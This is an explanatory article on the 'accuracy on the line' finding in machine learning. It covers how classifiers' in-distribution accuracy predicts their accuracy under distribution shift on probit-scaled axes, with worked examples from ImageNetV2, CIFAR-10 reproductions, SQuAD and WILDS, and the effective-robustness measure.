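# Accuracy on the line: how well in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

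## In-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and how they are plotted

Accuracy on the line is an empirical regularity in machine learning. When researchers train many models on one dataset, the models' accuracy on new data of the same kind often predicts their accuracy on somewhat different data, and on a suitable scale the relation across models is close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) named this regularity. It matters because developers can usually measure a model's accuracy on data like its training data, but they want to know how accurate it will be on different data.

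Most of the work concerns classifiers, which give each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from a training set of labeled examples, and its test accuracy is the share of examples it labels correctly in a separate test set. The usual theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as the failure of that assumption, $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$, where the subscripts stand for training and test. This broad definition covers changes in how the inputs look, how common each label is, or how the label depends on the input. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the task's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come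 from a different one.

Camera traps make a good example. These are cameras that ecologists leave in the wild and that heat or motion sets off. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, include one called iWildCam, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras and 182 animal species to tell apart. New photographs from the training cameras are ID data. Photographs from cameras that contributed nothing to the training set are OOD data, and they differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and the mix of animals that walk past. A model with standard training scored 47.0 on the first kind and 31.0 on the second. (The score here is macro F1, which averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.)

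Some or all of those 16 points may come from the OOD photographs being harder, rather than from the shift itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in pictures of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and dense wheat is harder for any model, including one trained in that region. A cleaner test would train a second model on data from the new region and compare the two models there, but people seldom have the labeled data this requires. This is less of a concern for iWildCam, because a random split decided which cameras went into the training set. Studies of the line mostly compare one model's accuracy on two test sets, so the gap can mix the effect of the shift with a difference in difficulty. The size of the gap is a separate question from how well one accuracy predicts the other.

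### Kinds of shift, and the datasets that recur

Miller and colleagues sort the shifts they study into four kinds. The mildest is the dataset reproduction, in which researchers collect new examples by repeating the procedure used to build an existing test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They did the same for ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

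The ImageNet reproduction, ImageNetV2, is an example of a slight shift. The team gathered new pictures from Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation images, dating from just after the original collection period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which pictures showed the named object. The team then chose ten pictures per class so that workers had selected them about as often as the original ones (73% of the time, against 71%). Average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the originals. When the team instead used the ten most often selected pictures per class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the originals. The team had checked the labels in both sets by hand, so the difference of about 14 points came from which correctly labeled pictures they chose from the same source.

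A second kind of shift is between benchmarks that different groups built from different sources but with compatible labels. A third kind is synthetic corruption, which adds fog, blur or noise to existing test images. The last kind arises in real use, as with the camera traps. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts more coarsely into natural ones, which leave the images unmodified, and synthetic ones, which alter them.

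| Training data | OOD test data | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small images, 10 classes | CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 | Reproductions of the test set |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, STL-10 | Other benchmarks with compatible labels |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 19 synthetic corruptions of the test images |
| ImageNet: photographs, 1,000 classes | ImageNetV2 | Reproduction with 10,000 new images |
| FMoW: satellite images, 62 types of building and land use | Images from 2016 onward | Years; the score is accuracy in the worst region |
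| iWildCam: camera-trap photographs, 182 species | Photographs from other cameras | Location |
| Camelyon17: patches of lymph-node tissue, tumor or no tumor | Patches from another hospital | Staining and imaging |

Test data called "in-distribution" sometimes matches the training distribution only approximately. ImageNet's training images came from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from Flickr, so even the standard test involves a small shift. Researchers still treat the validation set as ID.

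### One point per model

The basic experiment, as Miller and colleagues set it out, has three steps:

1. Train many models on samples from one distribution, $D$. They share the training distribution and otherwise vary in architecture, training-set size, optimization algorithm, random seed and so on.
2. Test every model on two test sets, one from $D$ and one from a second distribution, $D'$.
3. Plot one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

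A model lies on the diagonal $y = x$ if its accuracy is the same on both distributions. Each point also has sampling error. With 10,000 test images, as in ImageNetV2, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about one percentage point either side, so scatter smaller than that needs no other explanation.

The plot is still a standard first step in studying a new shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies it to changes in how labels are distributed across a dataset's sources, using accuracy on the group where the model does worst as the score. It reports no strong correlation, though over only five training runs. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for the correlation by regressing ID performance out of language models' OOD scores before comparing one OOD test with another.

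### Why the axes need a transform

An accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, and a straight line can. For CIFAR-10 and its reproduction, Recht and colleagues fitted the raw percentages with

$$\text{acc}_{new} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{orig} - 72.7\%.$$

A straight line fits well for the models tested, all of which scored above 83% on the original test set. But for a model with 40% accuracy on that set, the line predicts a negative accuracy on the new one. A model that guesses among the ten classes would get about 10% on both test sets, while the line predicts about −56%. So the true relation must bend somewhere, and a study with a wide enough range of models will show the bend.

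The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, corrects for this by stretching the accuracy scale near its ends. It is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so it maps an accuracy to the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, while accuracies below 50% become negative. A rise from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 units, and a rise from 89% to 99% covers 1.10. This matches the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Taori and colleagues instead use the logit transform, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and stretches the scale in a similar way. The two transforms have different units, so an intercept on one scale can't be compared directly with an intercept on the other.

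Statisticians have long used both transforms for proportions, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) applies the logit to 28 human accuracies close to 1, which makes their distribution close to normal. In studies of distribution shift, the main reason to use a transform is that accuracies then fit a line better. Miller and colleagues found that their linear trends were substantially more precise with a transform, and Recht and colleagues found that one probit line described every ImageNet model they tested, with accuracies from 21% to 83%.

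### Working through one line

On the probit scale the fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = \text{slope} \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + \text{intercept}.$$

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to the probit-transformed accuracies of 50 pretrained models on ImageNet (ID) and ImageNetV2 (OOD), and got a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.842. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.487, which the normal distribution function converts to a predicted OOD accuracy of 68.7%. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the probit value is 1.282, and the same steps give 0.903 and a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.7%.

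The intercept gives the prediction for a model with 50% ID accuracy, whose probit value is zero. Here it is $\Phi(-0.309)$, or 37.9%. The slope is the gain in OOD probit units for each ID probit unit. Although the slope is below 1 here, raising ID accuracy from 80% to 90% raises predicted OOD accuracy by 13 points, because the OOD accuracies are closer to 50%, where a probit unit corresponds to more percentage points. This is consistent with the slope of 1.11 that Recht and colleagues found using raw percentages for the same pair of test sets.

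As a check on the line, the table compares their published accuracies with the predictions of the probit line and of their own line through the raw percentages, $1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{orig} - 20.2\%$.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Probit line predicts | Raw line predicts | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
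| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 25.1% | 18.8% | 24.1% |

The first three are neural networks, and either line is accurate enough for the two stronger ones. Fisher vectors are an older technique with far lower accuracy. For them, the raw line misses by more than five points and the probit line by one.

R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. Baek and colleagues report 0.997 for ImageNetV2. R² is best read alongside the plot, because it doesn't measure how far the line lies below the diagonal, and for the same amount of scatter it rises when the models span a wider range of accuracies. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict OOD performance, shows two other ways a high R² can mislead. In one, a few very inaccurate models produced a high R² even though the ranking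 of the models was poorly predicted. In the other, the points lay close to a line, but the line sloped downward.

### Why a tight line is surprising

Older theory gave no reason to expect one. Work on domain adaptation, the problem of carrying a model from one distribution to another, had produced guarantees of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D'),$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ is some distance between the two distributions. With the total variation distance the proof takes one line. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to any single event, and "the model answers correctly" is an event. Its drawback is that two image collections which a computer can easily tell apart are almost as far from each other as possible, and the bound then allows any accuracy at all. Miller and colleagues credit Ben-David and colleagues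 with the first bound of a more useful sort, in 2006, which measures distance in a way that depends on the family of classifiers under study. Later authors sharpened it and extended it to other measures of error.

Even a good bound of this type leaves a wide band around the diagonal. AlexNet lost 12.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so, sampling error aside, any valid $d$ that covers it must be at least 12.5 points. With that value, PNASNet's 82.9% on ImageNet allows anything from 70.4% to 95.4% on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-152's 78.3% allows anything from 65.8% to 90.8%. The weaker model could therefore score 20 points above the stronger one. Their actual ImageNetV2 accuracies were 72.2% and 67.0%, in the same order and within half a point of the line. A bound on the gap makes OOD accuracy predictable only if it forces the two accuracies to be nearly equal, but here ID accuracy predicts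 OOD accuracy even though they differ by more than 10 points.

There were also practical reasons for doubt. Several studies had found models with nearly the same ID accuracy but quite different OOD accuracy. A model can also reach high ID accuracy by relying on a spurious feature, such as a background that correlates with a label in the training data, and then lose accuracy when the background changes.

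Accuracies don't have to fall on a line on the probit scale, as a construction from Miller and colleagues shows. If PNASNet's answer is replaced with a random guess on half of all inputs, its accuracy drops to about 41% on ImageNet and 36% on ImageNetV2. For a model with that ImageNet accuracy, the fitted line predicts about 30% on ImageNetV2. As the share of random guesses varies, the two accuracies trace a straight line when plotted directly, and therefore a curve on the probit scale. Nobody would want such a model, but it is easy to build, so the linear trend must depend on which models people train as well as on the two datasets.

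## Surveys of many models that found a straight line

Recht and colleagues found the first of these lines while checking image classifiers for overfitting. For about ten years, researchers had chosen classifier designs and settings partly by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, where a model does better on the images in a test set but no better on new ones. To measure this, Recht's team built new test sets that nobody had used for tuning.

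They split a model's drop in accuracy between the old and new test sets into three parts:

$$A(S) - A(S') = [A(S) - A(D)] + [A(D) - A(D')] + [A(D') - A(S')]$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $S$ is the old test set, $D$ is the distribution behind it, and $S'$ and $D'$ are their new counterparts. The adaptivity gap, $A(S) - A(D)$, is the effect of tuning models on the old test set. The distribution gap, $A(D) - A(D')$, is the effect of any shift between the old and new images. The rest is sampling error, which is small for test sets with thousands of images. One model's drop in accuracy doesn't show how much comes from tuning and how much from the shift, so the team tested many models. If later models scored higher because of tuning, their advantage would shrink on the new images, and the plot would flatten toward the right.

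### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from. They matched the mix of keywords within each class, and two graduate students on the team labeled the images following the original instructions. The models they tested on this set and on ImageNetV2 covered a decade of research, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best networks of the time.

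Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, from 2018, a broad range of neural networks had lost 4 to 10 points. On ImageNet, the best model's top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among the model's five best guesses) fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

The order of the models barely changed, as a selection from the CIFAR-10 results shows.

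| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 | 5 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

On the new ImageNet images, PNASNet fell from first place to third and NASNet-A Large rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2%.

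The gaps in the table shrink as accuracy rises, from 12.5 points for random features to 2.9 for the best network, because the slope on raw percentages is above 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the fitted slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, so each point gained on the old test set brought more than one point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting would instead make the gaps widen as accuracy rises. Recht and colleagues leave open the possibility that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope.

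They attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap, particularly to which images human annotators accepted. In support of this, accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how they chose the images for the new ImageNet test set. A line fit the results well under all three ways of choosing them.

Later work reduced the estimated size of the unexplained ImageNet drop. The team had matched new images to old ones by how often workers selected them. With only about ten workers per image, that frequency is a noisy estimate, and images chosen for a high estimate tend to have a lower true value. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias. Of the original drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points, an estimated 3.6 ± 1.5 remained unexplained. The correction implies that the new images were harder than the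 team had intended, which accounts for much of the drop. This doesn't conflict with the finding that the models' accuracies fall on a line.

### A reading-comprehension test

Image classifiers might have been a special case. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Each item has a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The score is F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, so it gives partial credit.

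The team built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, one each from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They matched passage lengths to the original and had crowdworkers write questions through almost the same process, so that the sets differed mainly in the source of the text. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, with the exact settings their developers had submitted. The slopes and R² values below are for raw F1 scores.

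| New test set | Average drop, models | Drop, humans | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The linear fit was weaker for the larger shifts, partly because of the scale of the axes. For Amazon, R² rose from 0.89 to 0.94 when both axes used the probit scale.

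The human scores help show whether the OOD data are simply harder, a question most studies of the line leave open. Graduate students and postdocs on the team practiced on 500 examples and then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. They lost 3 points on Amazon reviews, while the models lost 17 on average, so harder text can't be the whole explanation. The team also compared the test sets by answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning each question required, but none of these accounted for much of the drop.

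XLNet, which had the highest score on the original test, was well off the line on the New York Times set. It lost nearly 10 points there, while the average loss was under 4, though it did as well as expected on new Wikipedia passages. XLNet-123, a variant with almost the same original score, had no such drop. So even with an R² of 0.97 over 100 models, the line poorly predicted the score of the model that a leaderboard user would have picked first.

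### More than 3,000 models

By 2021, researchers had also found a linear trend in a reproduction of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Taori and colleagues had found linear trends for several natural shifts with a testbed of 204 ImageNet models. But most of this evidence came from dataset reproductions and from convolutional networks, the type of neural network then standard for images. John Miller, the first author of the SQuAD study, and his colleagues conducted a much larger survey for *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, 1,895 of them on CIFAR-10, and tested many of them on several datasets and at many points during training, for a total of about 100,000 evaluations.

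The table gives the pairs of datasets for which they report a linear trend, with R² on the probit scale.

| ID data | OOD data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
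| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | FMoW, later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, other textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | iWildCam, other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | iWildCam, other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The CIFAR-10 rows show that a tight line doesn't require carefully reproducing the original test set. The CINIC-10 and STL-10 images come from ImageNet, whereas CIFAR-10's come from Tiny Images, and R² is still above 0.99. The FMoW result is closer to practical use. The models were trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD test images date from 2016 to 2018. R² was at least 0.98 for both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of five world regions, which was usually Africa. Miller and colleagues left out models with less than 10% ID accuracy on this dataset to reduce noise.

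YCB-Objects is the only task in the table that isn't classification. A model is given a computer-generated picture of one object and estimates the object's position and orientation in three dimensions. To score an estimate, the team places a digital copy of the object in the true pose and in the estimated one, and measures the average distance between matching points. An estimate counts as correct if that distance is less than 10% of the object's diameter. The OOD pictures show the same objects on surfaces with different textures.

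The iWildCam results are much weaker. Models first trained on another dataset, ImageNet, followed a different line from models trained only on camera-trap photographs. For the second group, the fitted line accounts for only about half of the variation, so Miller and colleagues are generous to list this case among the precise trends. Noise probably explains some of the scatter, since many species have ten or fewer test photographs but count as much as any other species in the macro F1 score. When the team held weight decay, a training setting, at zero, the error bars of every model except AlexNet trained from scratch reached the line. But the error bars are wide, so this is weak evidence that the underlying relation is tight.

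The table also leaves out the shifts where the survey found no clear line, such as the hospital data in Camelyon17 and several CIFAR-10-C corruptions. It is good evidence that precise lines occur for quite different kinds of shift, but it doesn't show how often a new shift will have one.

### Changes that move a model along the line

A line fitted to many trained models could hide different trends among them. Large networks might follow one line and small ones another, or longer training might raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by varying one aspect of training at a time. On CIFAR-10 they used three kinds of model, with low, medium and high accuracy respectively: ridge regression (a linear method) applied directly to pixels, a random-features model, and a ResNet (a common convolutional network).

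- **Hyperparameters.** These are the settings a developer chooses before training. The team varied the strength of regularization, which discourages overly complex solutions, in all three kinds of model. They also varied the number of random features from 1 to 16,384, the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, and its learning rate from 0.00001 to 10.
- **Training time.** They trained ResNets for 350 passes through the data and tested them after every pass.
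- **Training set size.** They trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, or 2% to 80%. (The main text of the paper gives the lower end as 1%.)

On CIFAR-10.2, the models moved up and down the original line but stayed close to it, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. The results were nearly the same for CINIC-10 and the fog corruption. On FMoW, where a random forest replaced ridge regression, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy. For YCB-Objects, the team varied only the amount of training data, and R² was 0.98.

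Suppose a developer stops training one ResNet early and trains another to the end on a fifth of the data, and both reach the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. The line then predicts the same CIFAR-10.2 accuracy for both. More training data of the same kind raises OOD accuracy, but only by about as much as the rise in ID accuracy predicts. In these experiments, early stopping, which people often use to prevent overfitting, also gave no OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts.

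Methods other than neural networks had about the OOD accuracy that the shared line predicted, even though they are less accurate than modern networks and work very differently. The CIFAR-10 testbed included nearest neighbors, kernel machines and random forests, all working directly on pixels. A nearest-neighbor classifier finds the stored training images most similar to the new one and copies their label. A kernel machine draws a boundary between classes based on similarities to training examples, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

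The ImageNet testbed gives a stricter version of this test, because the team fitted the line to standard neural networks only. Classical models with much lower accuracy still fell fairly close to this line on ImageNetV2 and on three other shifts, including one to sketches and one to video frames. The line predicted these models' accuracy less well on three further datasets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied poses and scenes. Extending a line to models far less accurate than those used to fit it is therefore risky, even when it fits the original models well.

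### How far the result reaches

Miller and colleagues state the general claim as a conjecture. For certain shifts, such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, they propose that every model $f$ trained by empirical risk minimization (standard training, which minimizes average loss on the training data) satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi\!\left(\text{slope}\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f)) + \text{intercept}\right) - \text{acc}_{OOD}(f)\,\right| \leq 1\%.$$

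In words, the line predicts each such model's OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. They write that their experiments are evidence for this but "not ultimate proof". The claim is also hard to test. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the random-features model in the first table of this section extends two points either side of its score. One model's result on that test set is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model is within one point of the line.

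The restriction to standard training on the ID data matters because the team knew of models that follow a different trend, including ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training. The restriction may be too narrow, since nearest-neighbor classifiers follow the line even though they don't minimize an average loss. In 2021, the team knew of no way other than mixing in random guesses to move a model trained only on ID data far from the line on these shifts.

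The evidence supports a consistent relationship between ID and OOD accuracy among the models sampled. The experiments on training settings are somewhat stronger evidence than a comparison of published models, because the team deliberately changed the settings and saw both accuracies move together. They still don't show that higher ID accuracy causes higher OOD accuracy. More data or a deeper network may improve both by helping the model learn features that work on both distributions, and another way of raising ID accuracy might not do that.

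The thousands of points are also not independent tests. The 350 measurements from one training run come from successive versions of a single model, and all the models for a given shift share the same training data and test images. The networks may also be similar despite their different names. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks in their study made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, and suggested that standard practice may produce only a narrow range of models. The classical methods widen that range, but mostly at low accuracy. The line is a reasonable first guess for a highly accurate model built in an unfamiliar way, but a developer would still need OOD data to check it.

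### Newer models and related measures

*CNS-Bench* (2025) agrees with the general pattern, though on a smaller scale. It tests image classifiers on shifts whose severity increases gradually. Larger models lost less accuracy, but they also had higher ID accuracy, which was itself correlated with OOD accuracy. To separate the two, the study computed a partial correlation, which is the correlation between model size and OOD accuracy that remains after removing the effect of ID accuracy. For DeiT3, a family of vision transformers (a newer type of network than the convolutional ones), it was −0.358. At equal ID accuracy, the larger DeiT3 models tended to do slightly worse on the shifted images, so the gain from size came with the gain in ID accuracy. This fits what Miller and colleagues found when they varied the size of older networks, although a partial correlation within one family is a much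 less direct test than a plot of many models.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, the language-model study from late 2025, removes the effect of ID performance before comparing OOD tests and calls that shared effect "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)". The correlation had been surprising in image recognition in 2019.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a model's ImageNet score is a poor guide to its error rate on other image-classification problems, because that rate depends so much on how people collected the images. A ranking of models by ImageNet accuracy carries over better, since models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image benchmarks. This is a weaker claim than accuracy on the line, because a ranking can carry over even when the relation between the two accuracies is curved or loose. The ranking is enough for choosing between models with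 clearly different scores. To predict a model's OOD accuracy, a developer also needs the slope and intercept for the particular shift, and fitting those requires testing at least some models on labeled OOD data.

These results concern accuracy on shifted data. OOD detection is a different task, in which a model has to recognize inputs that don't come from its training distribution. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on this task and found that average detection performance first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, 76.19%, the rank correlation between ID accuracy and detection performance was a modest 0.38. Above that level, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy was no longer a good way to get better detection.

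## Effective robustness, the measure of how far a model lies above the line

If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, a higher OOD score doesn't show that a training method made a model more robust. The method may only have raised the model's ID accuracy, which the line predicts would raise its OOD score too. In 2020, Taori and colleagues noted that robustness papers typically claimed success when accuracy rose on a shifted test set, and they proposed a measure that controls for ID accuracy.

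Taori's team gives the example of one model with 80% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy, and a second with 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points from ID to OOD, while the first model's drops only 5. They would call the first model more robust.

The drop in accuracy isn't a good measure by itself either. On the CIFAR-10 reproduction, the drop shrinks as ID accuracy rises, even among models on the same line, so judging models by it would again favor those with high ID accuracy. A fair comparison needs an estimate of the OOD accuracy an ordinary model would have at the same ID accuracy.

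### Effective and relative robustness

The fitted line supplies that estimate. The baseline function $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues fit it only to standard models, meaning models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any method aimed at robustness. They use logit axes, and Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the function out as

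$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b),$$

where $w$ is the slope, $b$ is the intercept and expit is the inverse of the logit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its OOD accuracy minus this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{ID}(f)).$$

The fit uses transformed accuracies, but $\rho$ is in ordinary percentage points. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2. The probit line from the first section predicts 68.7% for it on ImageNetV2, so $\rho$ is 3.3 points. If the two models in the example above had been tested on these datasets, the first would have a $\rho$ of 6.3 points. The line predicts 81.7% for the second, so its $\rho$ would be −5.7 points.

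Relative robustness compares a model $f'$, trained with some robustness method, to the model $f$ that the same procedure gives without it:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f') - \text{acc}_{OOD}(f).$$

A useful robustness method should make both $\tau$ and $\rho$ positive. A better architecture that raises ImageNet accuracy from 80% to 90% along the line has a $\tau$ of 13 points but a $\rho$ of zero, because the line predicts the same gain from any other standard way of reaching 90%.

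Conversely, a method can move a model above the line while making it less accurate. Taori's team tested a ResNet-50 trained on blurred images, which has a $\rho$ of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNet accuracy is only 31.9%, compared with 76.1% for the same network trained normally, so its ImageNetV2 accuracy must also be about 40 points lower.

### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on substantially more data, which makes 194, and they don't explain the other 10. They call four of the natural shifts "dataset shifts", meaning that the OOD images come from a different collection. For each of these four, they measured ID accuracy on the ImageNet classes that match the OOD test set.

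| OOD test set | Contents | r² for standard models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Reproduction of the ImageNet test set | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames, 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 YouTube video frames, 24 broad classes | 0.83 |

They suggest that the YTBB-Robust fit is looser because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and because the video test sets are small. Test set size is not a convincing explanation on its own, since ImageNet-Vid-Robust has fewer than half as many images as YTBB-Robust but a better fit.

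Most robustness methods gave models little or no effective robustness on these shifts. Several of these methods alter or combine training images to add variety. ResNet-50 models trained with three of them, CutMix, AugMix and DeepAugment, had $\rho$ values of −1.1, −0.5 and 0.7 on ImageNetV2. The standard models in the published results range from about −0.9 to 1.0, so these values are close to the ordinary scatter around the line.

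Training on more data was the main exception, though the gains were small and inconsistent. The figures below are again for ImageNetV2.

| Model | Extra training data | ρ, points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | about 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from JFT, a Google dataset | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

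A single $\rho$ near 1 is weak evidence because standard models vary so much. The Instagram result is more convincing because all four ResNeXt models have a $\rho$ between 1.3 and 1.6. But five BiT models, which were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of almost 22,000 classes, all lie 0.3 to 1.4 points below the line. The ResNet-152 with the largest gain in the table was trained on part of the same collection, so the source of the extra data can't by itself explain which models gain.

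Even the successful models stayed far from the diagonal, where a model would lose no accuracy under the shift. NoisyStudent, for example, has 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The baseline predicts a drop of 8.6 points, and the actual drop was 7.5 points, about an eighth smaller.

To see whether the amount of data matters on its own, Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the ImageNet training set, from half down to a thirty-second of it, and on 500, 250 and 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This agrees with later CIFAR-10 experiments by Miller and colleagues. Taori's team points out that a random subset of ImageNet contains the same kinds of images as the whole, whereas Instagram or JFT may add different ones. Their experiments also couldn't show whether extra data starts to help only beyond ImageNet's size.

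#### Gains on video frames and artwork

Two further tests measure whether a model's answer stays correct across neighboring video frames. The ID score is accuracy on one chosen frame per clip. The OOD score also includes up to 20 similar frames nearby and counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of them.

Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes chosen to make the model fail. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points but an average $\tau$ of −8.5. The $\tau$ average covers only variants of ResNet-50, whose average $\rho$ was 4.3. These models lost less accuracy between neighboring frames than the line predicts, but their starting accuracy was so low that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the hardest frames. On YTBB-Robust, the average $\tau$ was −0.7.

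Some methods did achieve both kinds of robustness on a particular shift. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a $\rho$ of 5.4 and a $\tau$ of 6.3 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model had a $\rho$ of 22.7 and a $\tau$ of 5.7. Models trained on more data reached a $\rho$ of up to 29.1 there, although their training data may have included such renditions. These effects are much larger than any on ImageNetV2, so a blanket claim that robustness methods fail on natural shifts is too strong. However, the team found no method other than more varied data that helped across several natural shifts.

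### Synthetic corruptions as a guide to natural shifts

Natural OOD data are expensive to collect, while a program can add noise or blur to any image. If robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural shifts, developers could test on synthetic data instead. Taori and colleagues tested whether it does by computing each model's effective robustness on a synthetic shift and on a natural one, then correlating the two across the non-standard models.

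For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with average robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. For ObjectNet, both correlations were slightly negative. Robustness to corruptions predicted accuracy on single video frames better, with correlations of 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust, but these still leave most of the variation unexplained.

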